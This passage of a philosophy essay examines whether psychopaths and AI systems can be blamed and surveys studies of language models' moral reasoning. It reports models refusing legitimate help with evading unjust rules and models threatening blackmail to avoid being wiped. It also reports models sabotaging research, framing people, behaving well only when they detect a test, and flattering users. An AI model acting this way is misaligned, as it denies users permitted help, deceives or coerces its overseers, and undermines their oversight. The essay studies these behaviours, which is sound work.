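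These results weaken the case for giving up on psychopaths, but they mainly concern behaviour, as do the findings about children whose parents were taught to show approval and disapproval consistently. McGeer needs evidence that people who have stopped offending now see their victims' pain as a reason not to offend, and a lower reoffending rate is not evidence of that.

### Which failure each theory needs

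Saying that psychopaths lack moral understanding might mean that they do not know an act is wrong, that they do not care, or that they know and care but cannot control themselves. The studies give little support to the claim about knowledge, if knowing means being able to say which acts are wrong and which are worst. They support a modest claim about control, but only for people with the impulsive traits.

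A failure to care would explain most of the evidence, including the crimes, the missing cortisol response and the students' willingness to do what they called unacceptable. But researchers have inferred this failure more often than they have measured it, and empathy tests, which should detect it, have mostly not confirmed it.

Talbert can accept all of this. To hold a psychopath responsible, he requires only that the psychopath know he is hurting someone and carry on regardless, and nearly all the evidence is compatible with that. To exempt psychopaths, Wallace and Nelkin have to show that they are *unable* to treat other people's interests as reasons. A failure to care is not enough, because plenty of ordinary wrongdoers do not care either. Brink asked for the same kind of proof about control, and small average deficits do not provide it. The evidence at present favours holding most people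 with the diagnosis responsible.

Some psychopaths may still be unreachable. Suppose five people in a group of a hundred psychopaths are wholly unable to take in moral criticism, and the other ninety-five are as able as anyone else. The group's average score on a test of moral understanding would then be slightly low. It would be just as low if all hundred had a slight difficulty and nobody was unreachable. The difference matters to courts and victims, who have to deal with individuals, but a correlation of .14 is compatible with both cases.

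### What a questionnaire leaves out

Uptake is a response to criticism, but nobody criticised the participants in these experiments on moral judgement. They judged strangers or imagined themselves in emergencies, with no victim in front of them and nobody asking them to answer for something they had done. Marshall and colleagues complain that all the studies they combined used situations people hardly ever meet, such as having to steal a drug for a dying wife. Many people can see at once what a stranger ought to do but find excuses when they are criticised themselves. Correct answers therefore show at most that someone has the knowledge that uptake requires.

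The tests may also measure how well people have learned to give the expected answers. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers report that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits reason unusually about a wider range of moral questions than adults with such traits. They do not know whether the adults have matured or have become better at making a good impression. If the adults have matured, moral understanding can grow even in people with these traits, which would lend some support to McGeer's view. But they may only have become better at impressing researchers, in which case they resemble the watched thief in the version where he can only repeat what he is told.

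A better test would track how someone behaves after a real complaint. Suppose the manager explains to the watched thief what his thefts have cost his colleague, and the camera then breaks. If he leaves his colleague's locker alone and stops short-changing customers, whom the manager never mentioned, he has most likely taken in the criticism. If he goes on stealing, he may be unable to take it in or he may be refusing to. To have good reason to think him unable, the manager would need to see how he responds to other complaints, including some from people he likes and some about things he could easily give up. Such a test would be hard to run in a prison or a forensic hospital, where most known psychopaths are, because people there know their release may depend on their behavior.

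## Whether trained AI systems can be blamed

People normally assume that an adult can take in moral criticism, so anyone who wants to exempt a psychopath has to show that he can't. Few people make the same assumption about a trained AI system, such as a language model or the software that drives a car, whose dispositions come from training on data and feedback. When such a system harms someone, many philosophers think that others may correct, restrict or replace it but cannot properly blame it. Some point out that these systems feel nothing, others that they do not understand moral reasons or never commit themselves to anything. Not every theory of human responsibility requires all three capacities, so a machine that lacked one would not be exempt on every theory.

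### Pride, shame and pain

Kenneth Himma argues in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009) that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience conscious states such as pride and shame. Carissa Véliz, as Barrow (2022) summarises her view, similarly holds that when Google's VisionAI turned out to be racist, people were outraged at those who had designed and deployed it, not at the algorithm, because people do not treat something that isn't sentient as a moral agent.

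People may be ready to blame machines. *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies in which 628 participants read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that kept it, and in the first two studies this difference was about the same for machines as for human beings. But participants who gave a high blame rating may have meant little more than that something went wrong, and people can blame things that are not blameworthy.

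Some followers of Strawson have a more principled reason for requiring feeling. They say that resentment and guilt are emotions, and that a member of the moral community must be able to feel them as well as be their target. A system that only imitates emotions cannot really demand goodwill from anyone, and it has no will of its own to express. Resenting it would be like resenting a coffee table after banging your knee on it. On this view, a machine could become responsible, but only if it acquired a real emotional life.

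Theories of human responsibility give this premise limited support. Strawson's late list of conditions for acting responsibly mentions no feelings. Wallace requires the ability to grasp moral reasons and act on them, while Scanlon and Talbert ask what an act shows about the agent's view of other people. Shoemaker requires empathy, but he allows that it may be seeing what matters to someone else as a possible reason, without sharing that person's feelings. Darwall and Macnamara treat guilt as essential, but even they might accept a system that recognised a wrong, made amends and acted differently afterwards, if it could do all this without feeling bad.

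Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent needs access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be in it, as there is with pain. It is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other mental work. Philosophers imagine a "zombie" that has only access consciousness. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove but feel no pain.

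Semler goes through the abilities that moral agency requires and looks for one that depends on feeling. Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn, for example, believes that Switzerland is a country, and relies on this when she packs her passport for Zurich, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any sensation of wanting. Some moral concepts, such as equality, also seem to involve no particular feeling. She then argues that neither responding to moral reasons nor moral understanding depends on feeling.

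Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, though, so a critic could say that Kaitlyn's unfelt belief counts as a belief only because she could call it to mind and feel sure of it. Semler can answer that the leading theories define beliefs by what they represent or what they do, and that only theories based on pleasure tie desire to feeling. This answer is harder to give for the concept of pain. The rapist whom Wonderly quotes had not found fear unpleasant and could not see why it mattered to his victims. If someone who feels nothing cannot see why pain matters, then the absence of feeling is important, but only because it prevents moral understanding.

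Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, also denies that consciousness is necessary, and argues that a sophisticated AI system without it could still be a proper object of reactive attitudes such as love, and so of moral concern. But something can be a proper object of love without being a proper object of blame. Parents love newborn babies, whom nobody blames, and Strawson thought that some kinds of love are compatible with the objective attitude.

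### Explaining without justifying

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, defends the objective attitude towards AI under each of Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. Tollon argues that AI systems are not responsible in the attributability sense, because they care about nothing, and any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. They are not answerable, because they make no judgements. Netflix might tell a viewer that it recommended a show because of her viewing history or a sponsorship deal, but this only explains the recommendation. To justify it, someone would have to appeal to standards outside the system. AI systems are also not accountable, because they cannot weigh other people's interests or take up another person's point of view.

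Tollon compares anger at an AI system with anger at a phone that shows an error just as its owner is ordering discounted running shoes. Some irritation makes sense, because the phone has frustrated the owner's goal. But anger at a wrongdoer responds to poor regard for others and includes a wish for revenge, which would be absurd to feel towards a phone.

The claim about where an AI system's values come from is weak by itself, because Wolf's JoJo got his values from his father, a sadistic dictator, and Watson would still call him cruel. The claim about judgement is dated, because Tollon was writing before the release of ChatGPT, and language models now produce justifications as readily as technical explanations. However, the justification a model produces may have had nothing to do with what it did.

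A few months after ChatGPT's release, Elizabeth Cargile Williams (2023) thought, in *Rage Against the Machine*, that it could only imitate a moral exchange because it lacked the understanding, consistency and embodied experience that human moral relationships require. Williams added that people's emotional reactions to machines will not make machines responsible until the machines can reason with us and help shape our moral norms.

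Semler also holds that existing systems fall short in understanding, although she rejects the requirement of consciousness. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, submitted in January 2025, she argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents. But she concludes that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems have only minimal moral competence, and that they lack mental states and so do not act intentionally.

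Of the three reasons for exempting AI, the lack of moral understanding has the most support from theories of human responsibility. Watson, Wallace, Darwall, McKenna and Nelkin all make some form of moral understanding a condition of blame, and only those who agree with Talbert would disregard its absence. This reason is also the most likely to become outdated. Tollon's examples from 2022 are a phone, a self-driving car and a recommendation system, and what was true of them may not be true of a language model in 2026.

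### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, exempts language models from responsibility because of how they work. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to bear commitments, which requires that its thoughts mean something to the agent itself and that it can regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has broken it, because she understood that she was bound to keep it.

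Keshet thinks a language model is like the thermometer. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure then picks one, often partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet argues that randomness does not make anyone the author of a sentence, although it may look like choice. Keshet says the same about models that generate several lines of reasoning and select one. They select by likelihood, consistency or a score that somebody else has defined, and not because they recognise one reason as better than another.

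Keshet is right about randomness. Pereboom similarly argued that people would not control a choice that depended on chance. But describing how a system works at a low level does not show what it lacks at a higher one. A complete list of the neurons firing in a person's brain would not mention a promise she had made, either. In *Against Coercion* (November 2026), Sekatskaya argues that critics of this kind confuse what training rewards with the mechanism that training produces. If the most efficient way to predict text about honesty or risk is to build an internal model of honesty or risk, then training a system to predict text may give it such a model. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, but developers later reward or penalise answers that the model has produced by sampling.

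Keshet's requirement of commitment is doubtful too. He supports it by contrasting a man who deliberately deceives someone with a man who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The second man is not to blame, but he hasn't acted at all. Someone who trips a stranger on a whim does act, and people blame him although he was not committed to anything. Watson's idea that adopting an end means taking a stand comes closest to what Keshet needs. Wallace requires only a power, which a person may never use.

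Keshet also observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two. Many people contradict themselves in this way, so models differ from them here only if models cannot notice and resolve the conflict when someone points it out. An experiment could test whether they can.

### The ruthless taxi

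Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, take the opposite view. They describe two taxi drivers. Travis, a human who cares only about profit, is driving down a long, narrow lane one night when he sees a man lying in the road. He cannot drive around the man, and turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is there, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit. It has learned that obeying traffic rules usually serves this goal, but that breaking them can be more efficient when no one is watching. When Tesber detects a man lying in the same lane, it infers that running him over is the most efficient option and does so.

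Altehenger and colleagues think that if Travis is ruthless, so is Tesber, and that disapproval fits them both. They claim only that Tesber is blameworthy in the attributability sense, and the blame they have in mind is a negative moral evaluation together with disapproval, without anger. They do not say that anyone should resent or punish it.

Altehenger and colleagues base their argument on a theory developed by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this theory, an agent is blameworthy for an act if it acted because it wants something bad for its own sake, or because it lacks a desire for something good for its own sake, such as not killing people. To apply the theory to Tesber, they have to show that a machine can have desires, that Tesber lacks the relevant desire and that this lack explains what it did.

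Altehenger and colleagues go through the main theories of desire. On the first, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed in this way towards profit. On the second, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and a state in a machine can get its function from a designer or from learning. On the third, which Arpaly and Schroeder prefer, to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. When Louis is dancing with Ella and steps back at the right moment, she smiles, which makes him more likely to step back the next time. On this theory, he therefore wants her to smile. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, so if engineers trained Tesber with profit as the reward, it wants profit. A fourth theory identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure. On whether Tesber has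 desires in this sense, Altehenger and colleagues say only that nobody yet knows whether machines can feel.

It is harder to show that a missing desire explains an act. Crops fail because the rains did not come, not because aliens failed to give every creature on Earth eternal life, even though that would also have saved the crops. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, the difference is that the rains could easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues add that an engineer could easily have given Tesber a desire not to kill people. Nobody could easily have given a toddler or a dog that desire, so neither is blameworthy for lacking it.

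This is an odd way to distinguish a ruthless taxi from an innocent dog, since it makes Tesber blameworthy partly because somebody else could have built it differently. It may also exempt the psychopath as philosophers imagine him. If he could never easily have wanted not to hurt people, then his lack of that desire does not explain his cruelty. Yet Altehenger and colleagues rely on philosophers who think that psychopaths are blameworthy in this sense. They say that they could, if necessary, accept that toddlers and some animals are blameworthy too, because this kind of blame does not justify harsh treatment. If they accepted that, calling Tesber blameworthy would mean little more than calling a dog vicious.

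The two drivers also differ. Travis presumably knows that the man in the road wants to live and that nearly everyone would see this as a reason to stop, but he dismisses it. Tesber detects a man and compares the time each option would take, but nothing in the story suggests that the man's interest in staying alive enters the calculation, even as something to set aside. Its attitude to him is more like that of a bear to the person it mauls. A language model could be different, because the text it learns from is full of people making claims on each other. If a model represented someone's interests as a reason that other people would offer, and then gave that reason no weight, it would have dismissed a claim as the watched thief does when he cannot take up criticism. There would then be as good a case for blaming the model as for blaming him.

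### Engineered values and weak responsiveness

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that no robot is responsible for anything, because engineers gave it its goals and it cannot shed them, which makes it in effect a manipulated agent. Altehenger and colleagues reply that manipulation may make it unfair to punish someone but does not change what he is like. If neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless, he would still be ruthless. This is plausible for a character that lasts. Levy's story about a neuroscientist who can reverse her operation the next day is far-fetched for a man, but developers can ordinarily do something close to this to a model. Attributionists who count only lasting attitudes as an agent's own will have trouble identifying which of a model's attitudes qualify.

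Sekatskaya thinks outside interference matters more. She argues that current language models already show some responsiveness to reasons, in a weak sense taken from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A weakly responsive agent would, in at least some possible situation, recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. For example, someone assessing a friend's mediocre novel cannot be both a perfectly honest critic and a kind friend, and no fixed rule determines what she should say. Sekatskaya thinks a model in this position can manage only if it keeps track of what the other person wants and why.

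Brink rejected this standard as too low for human beings and required them to respond to good reasons *regularly*. It also matters which reasons a model responds to. If it softens its verdict on the novel, it may be responding to the writer's feelings, or only to a pattern in what earlier users rewarded, much as the watched thief responds to the camera.

Sekatskaya defends digital agency, but she places current models somewhere between tools and full agents, without the freedom that she connects with praise and blame. To be free, in her view, a system would also have to initiate actions itself, keep its beliefs and intentions over long periods, and have a stable personality that changes from within, in line with its own values. She regards it as manipulation when developers change a system's values from outside without its consent.

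### What blaming a machine achieves

Blaming some AI systems might have a point even if none of them were blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that if blaming AI systems would still serve enough of blame's useful functions, people have some reason to blame them, though other reasons may outweigh it. Their argument covers only systems that are agents in a minimal sense, which they take from the philosopher Christian List. Such a system represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and acts on what it represents to pursue those goals.

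A storm is not an agent even in this sense, and hardly anyone thinks a storm is to blame for the damage it does. If cursing a storm would have the same useful effects as blaming an AI system, then those effects cannot be what makes the AI system a suitable target of blame.

Altehenger and Menges set aside retribution, one traditional purpose of blame. They do not believe that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer. They also doubt that blame could make an AI system suffer, because they see no reason to think it would cause the system pain or, as a rule, frustrate its desires.

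Blame can also *change behaviour*. A supervisor could reprogram a system after reviewing people's complaints, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. In some ways this might work better than blaming people, because a machine has no weakness of will and need not respond by accusing its accuser. Campbell's dog, which stole its master's lunch, easily passes this part of the test, but a storm fails because it cannot learn. The system needs only a signal that it did badly, and a low score would work as well as an angry sentence. Blame in this sense, which is how Schlick understood it, is hard to distinguish from training.

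A third use of blame is to start a *conversation* about whether what happened was wrong. When Altehenger and Menges wrote, they thought that AI systems, including ChatGPT, could not take part in such a conversation because the systems could not explain or justify their decisions. They also doubted that ChatGPT could ask for forgiveness. But people improve their own moral thinking by discussing the crimes of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who are dead. They could have the same kind of discussion about a self-driving car that puts speed before the safety of pedestrians.

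The dead are a doubtful comparison, since slaveholders could have understood the criticism when they acted. After a storm, people discuss whether the warnings came in time and whether the flood walls were high enough, but not whether the storm had a good enough reason to turn inland. The car is different because people can criticise its priorities, but they can also criticise a badly drafted traffic law without blaming it.

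Altehenger and Menges borrow from Talbert and Smith the idea that blame is a form of protest. Pedestrians who protest against the car's priorities make clear to themselves and others that their safety matters, whether or not the car can register the protest. Unlike hail, the car may be a proper target of protest, but only if its priorities express disregard, which Altehenger and colleagues tried to establish with the case of Tesber. If the priorities do not express disregard, only the effects on the protesters could justify the protest, and villagers who protested together against hail might feel just as defiant and united.

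According to Shoemaker and Vargas, blame also signals to other people which norms the blamer cares about and shows solidarity with the victim. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A customer who objects angrily shows everyone in the room that she opposes racial discrimination. Someone who curses a storm may express sympathy with its victims, but she cannot show commitment to a norm, because the storm has not broken one. Still, the signal does not require its target to be an agent. Suppose a soap dispenser's sensor fails to detect dark skin, and a woman swears at it on behalf of her colleague. She sends the same signal as the customer, although the dispenser has no goals or beliefs. Her anger makes sense because the people who made the dispenser should have treated everyone equally.

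Finally, blame helps people *manage relationships*, as Scanlon argued. Altehenger and Menges take an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which the butler Stevens believes that a great butler takes the utmost care over the staff plan. If Stevens became careless, his employer might give the task to someone else. Suppose a household uses an AI system instead, and after years of good work the system begins to prioritize online bargain-hunting over the staff plan. The household stops relying on it and orders a new one. Altehenger and Menges count this as blame too, and think people respond in much the same way to charities and pets that disappoint them.

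Scanlon's account excludes storms, because a party to a relationship must be able to make decisions and to meet the relationship's standards regularly, not by accident. But the household's response illustrates well Wallace's complaint that Scanlon leaves the blame out of blame, since people also replace a boiler that has become unreliable without necessarily thinking any worse of it.

These uses of blame therefore do not justify blaming a storm and an AI system equally. But blame is wrong for a storm mostly because a storm has no priorities and breaks no norms, rather than because blaming it would help nobody. To know whether blame suits an AI system, we would likewise have to know what the system is like.

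### Blame that cannot hurt its target

Altehenger and Menges reply to the view that only blameworthy agents may be blamed. They say that the usual objection to blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is that it is unfair, unjust or undeserved, and that this objection assumes the blame harms the person. If blame doesn't harm an AI system, the objection doesn't apply. They accept that blaming a machine can distract people from a designer or company that is to blame, but they treat this as one consideration among others.

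This reply works against Wallace, who objected that such blame is unfair, but not against Darwall or McKenna, who think it rests on a mistake about the agent or the act. That mistake remains even when the target feels nothing. Altehenger and colleagues similarly compare blaming a target that is not blameworthy with being amused by a joke that is not funny, where the response does not fit its object even though no one suffers.

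We also cannot be sure that blame is harmless to an AI system. Altehenger and Menges count frustrating a desire as a way of harming someone, and they are willing to say that AI systems have desires. If blame leads a system to change its priorities, as they hope it will, its earlier goal goes unfulfilled. They could reply that an unfulfilled goal harms only a being that minds, but then feeling would matter after all, at least to what counts as harm.

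It is also unclear whether what they defend is still blame. Suppose the customer in the restaurant knows the robot waiter is not blameworthy and shouts at it only to show other people where she stands. She is putting on a display, which was Bennett's objection to treating blame as a technique. If she sincerely blames the robot, she believes that it has treated someone with disregard, and the usefulness of her shouting is no evidence for that belief.

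Altehenger and Menges say they want to stay neutral about what blame is, and they count calmly unfriending someone on social media as an example of blame. On such a broad definition, people can certainly blame AI systems. But defenders of the objective attitude would have little reason to object, since correcting, distrusting and replacing a system are all ways of managing it.

### Companies and their members

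List compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups. In a passage that Altehenger and Menges quote, he says that there is no conceptual reason why an AI system could not be a moral agent with the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, although building one would be technically difficult. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks why machines could not be responsible for what they do if companies, which are not human beings either, can be. People blame tobacco companies themselves for lying about cigarettes, not only the executives who were in charge. In Scanlon's example, a ferry company causes an accident with many casualties, and the authorities might then withdraw their trust by revoking its licence.

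The comparison with companies counts against the idea that a responsible agent must have feelings of its own, since few people think that a company feels ashamed in addition to its employees. But as Semler points out, companies have conscious members. When a victim's family writes to the ferry company, the directors can see that they were careless with other people's lives, feel ashamed and change how the company runs its ferries. The company can take in criticism because the people in it can. An AI system has nobody inside it who could do this. Its developers can read the complaints and alter the system, but then they are answering for it as an owner answers for a dog. So companies give us reason to think that uptake need not happen in a single mind, but not that it can happen without human minds.

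List also proposes backing an AI system with assets or insurance, so that the system or its legal representative could pay fines and compensation. This would help victims who would otherwise have nobody to claim from. It would not amount to blame, since insurers also pay for damage that is nobody's fault, such as damage from hail.

Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for their actions. She observes that if Tommy destroys Marvin's house, our judgement will depend on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. She thinks no existing AI system is either kind of agent, but a future one might be only the first kind, and could then wrong Marvin without being to blame. She adds that even a fully responsible machine could not fill every role in the moral community if it lacked consciousness. Marvin might agree that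 it was responsible for destroying his house and still not want an apology from something that could not feel sorry.

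## Whether language models respond to moral reasons

Most philosophers who exempt a language model from blame would do so because they think it cannot take up moral criticism. Keshet's argument rests on how the models work, but whether a particular model can take up criticism is an empirical question. If a user tells almost any current model that its answer was cruel, it will apologise and write a kinder one. This does not settle the question, because the watched thief could learn to do the same.

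### Criticism in conversation and in training

When a user criticises a model during a conversation, the complaint can affect every later reply, because the model produces each reply from all the text so far. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns text into more text. The complaint therefore stops having any effect when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it in notes that the model receives next time. Most people would hesitate to say that the persuaded thief had learned anything if he came to work each morning with no memory of the manager's speech, and left the locker alone only on days when he found a note about it in his pocket.

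Developers can also act on a criticism by training the model further. They give it examples of better behaviour or score its answers, then adjust its weights to make better answers more likely. The change affects every later conversation, but the model has no chance to answer the criticism. Training therefore looks like modification, as with the medication that stopped the treated thief.

Unlike medication, the text that developers use in training can contain reasons why one act is better than another. If a model behaves better in new situations after training on explanations, but not after training on examples without them, then the content of the reasons has made a difference. This is still not quite uptake, because the model could not question the explanations. But children also learn much of what they know about right and wrong from explanations they are too young to question.

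### Recognising a moral reason

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes analytical competence from practical competence. Analytical competence is recognising reasons and knowing which acts they support, while practical competence is being disposed to act on those reasons. Someone can have either without the other. Lazar's research group has mostly tested analytical competence, and current models do well at it.

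In 2025 the group asked models and people to read twelve short stories, pick out the morally relevant facts, say what reasons those facts gave, and reach a conclusion. Judges who did not know which analyses came from models liked the models' analyses at least as much as the human ones, although the models did worse relative to people when the group added irrelevant detail to the stories. In a later experiment with 1,000 stories, the models picked out much the same facts with or without several kinds of added distraction. Lazar admits that the test may have been too easy to show differences between good models.

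The group also re-examined a test for which philosophers had written detailed marking criteria. The best models had scored only 60 to 70 per cent, but nobody knew how well people would have done. Lazar and a colleague asked models to write the criteria themselves, following the instructions the philosophers had received. The models scored as high as 89 per cent at this task, and their criteria were less ambiguous than the philosophers'.

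These results count against Semler's conclusion that language models have only minimal moral competence, at least in moral analysis. But they have the same weakness as studies of psychopaths' moral judgements, because an agent can know the right answer without being moved by it. Lazar also points out that whoever reduces a real situation to 500 words has already picked out most of what matters.

Further evidence would be needed to show that a language model takes up moral reasons. The model should apply a reason it has learned to dissimilar cases, and its responses should change when it is given good arguments but not when it is merely pressured. The reasons it gives should be the ones that produced its response, and its conduct should change after it apologises.

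### Carrying a reason over to new cases

A thief who has understood a complaint about stealing from a colleague's locker should also stop short-changing customers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with Claude, Anthropic's language model, in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one of their fictional tests, an AI system reads a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the system. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did the wrong thing 22 per cent of the time.

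The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which Claude faced similar temptations and declined. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then made new examples by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and stay within society's rules, and removed these instructions before training. Claude declined in both sets but said more about its ethical obligations in the new one. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on nearly three times as much similar data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

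A very different set of examples worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of the data. In these, the user rather than Claude faced a temptation, such as getting round some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and asked Claude for advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, a statement written largely by Askell and Carlsmith that asks Claude to be honest, act on good values and not undermine human oversight. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, so conversations about ethical dilemmas did little good unless the advice in them was good. Training on the rewritten advice also improved the model's behaviour in separate audits for other kinds of misconduct, which training on declined temptations had not done.

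This is the best evidence so far that models are capable of uptake. The advice concerned other people's problems, yet it changed what the model did when it was threatened itself. Similarly, a woman who has worked out why a friend should not deceive his employer may find it harder to deceive her own.

A sceptic can find support in the same experiments. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the test gave the AI system a name other than Claude, although the reasons against sabotage don't depend on the name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the test as the opening of a story and behaves like the AI systems in science fiction. If so, the model may have shown less ill will than it seemed to, just as a novelist who writes a blackmailer's lines has not blackmailed anyone. But this would also suggest that the reasons the model learned belong to a character it does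 not always play. After training on documents about the constitution, models even answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think, which recalls the watched thief who can only repeat what the manager tells him.

The form of the training also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to some training conversations. The model improved faster on the tests, even though it never needed the tools and their descriptions gave it no moral reasons.

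A model may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a researcher recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in Anthropic's evaluations, but had also become much better at recognising tests. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended on being watched. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on examples close to the blackmail test, misbehaved far more often than its successors in situations unlike its training.

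Seven months after that paper, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave well, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on the team that studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, the company that reported the earlier success.

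OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similarly disappointing results. The researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour made the model worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Anthropic had better results with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. In another, the effect of such documents survived later training. The companies used different models and documents, and either could explain why their results differ.

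Kutasov and Lindsey disagree less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training, on examples of the right act, generalised poorly, and they claim only that explanations generalise further. Lazar's work on coherence may help to show where even explanations stop working. A model that would choose helping ten people over an unrelated benefit should be at least as ready to choose helping a hundred. Lazar and two colleagues built 100 series of this kind, each with seven steps, and compared every step with 30 other statements. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, while a model without the later stages of training scored 10 per cent. The models' choices were more orderly on subjects close to those that alignment training covers. Lazar suspects that on other subjects the character built by training gives way to the mixture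 of characters underneath, but his group has not yet tested this.

People do not always carry a moral reason over to new cases either. A man who sees why he should not read his wife's messages may read his employees' without a second thought. Lazar observes that people are seldom coherent, and that institutions and other people's reactions restrain their behavior. A model should therefore not have to carry a reason over to every new case to count as responding to it. Some versions of Claude have carried reasons over from giving advice to facing temptation themselves. Those situations are quite different, but nobody knows how much further the reasons would carry over.

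### Arguments and pressure

Someone who takes criticism seriously changes her mind when the criticism is good, not just because the critic is angry or persistent. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A model that withdraws a correct moral verdict because the user is upset has responded to the user's displeasure rather than to a reason.

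Training can reduce this tendency. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents research ways to reduce ten common faults of language models, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and tested it on a model in training runs of about half an hour. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a new benchmark, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

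This suggests that models can learn to resist pressure, but not that they can distinguish pressure from argument. A model that never changed its answers would score very well on a test of sycophancy, even though criticism could not reach it.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied whether models respond to good reasons. They used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most of them the rule did not deserve obedience, as when a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censors or a workplace had changed a rule retroactively. Others involved fair rules, for comparison. The researchers kept only cases in which a reasonable person would immediately see the injustice, and gave them to 18 model versions from seven families.

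The models gave usable help with 24.6 per cent of the requests about bad rules and 4.2 per cent of those about fair ones. In the other cases they refused outright, or offered sympathy, general information or legal alternatives instead of what the user had asked for. A request for dangerous knowledge might justify a refusal, but the models also declined 59.6 per cent of the requests about bad rules that required no such knowledge. In more than half of their refusals about bad rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience before declining.

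Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the reasons against a rule and then ignore them. A sceptic may compare this to a psychopath who can state moral reasons but is not moved by them, but the reasons did have some effect, since models helped about 20 percentage points more often when the rule was bad, and 33 points more often when the request needed no dangerous knowledge. The study may also exaggerate how often models ignore a reason they have recognised. A language model judged the responses, and it found discussion of the reasons more often than human reviewers did. It also marked about 70 per cent of the unhelpful responses as mentioning some separate harm. The researchers think that figure is too high, but where a response did mention a separate harm, the model may have weighed one reason against another.

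Grok-4 helped with 58 per cent of the requests about bad rules, but also with a third of those about fair ones, so it was more permissive but no better at distinguishing between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with between 8 and 11 per cent of the requests about bad rules, and letting the main GPT-5.4 model reason at length before answering made no difference. Claude and Gemini were best at telling the two kinds of rule apart. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and later versions may behave differently.

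Lazar blames training for these refusals and thinks the models are capable of judging better. Developers have a reason to make models suspicious, because people who want help with something harmful often invent a justification that a model usually can't check. Some of the training conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used included made-up circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with a harmful request. A model that learns to resist false justifications may also learn to disregard true ones.

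Lazar had a more encouraging experience when he was looking for people who had asked online how to get round unjust rules. OpenAI's Codex refused to help him. Claude was reluctant and explained why, but was reassured once he had addressed its concerns. Someone capable of uptake would respond the same way. But this is only one anecdote, and a false reassurance might have worked just as well. A proper experiment would challenge a model's moral verdict with a sound objection in some conversations and an equally long complaint with no argument in others, then compare how often the model changed its verdict.

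Human beings, too, often accept an objection without changing what they do. A clerk may agree that a rule is absurd and apply it anyway. People assume that he understands the objection but cares more about keeping his job, and they may blame him for that. A model that discusses an unjust rule and then refuses to help might be like the clerk. Or its discussion of the rule might have had no connection with the refusal, in which case the discussion is no evidence of why it refused.

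### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

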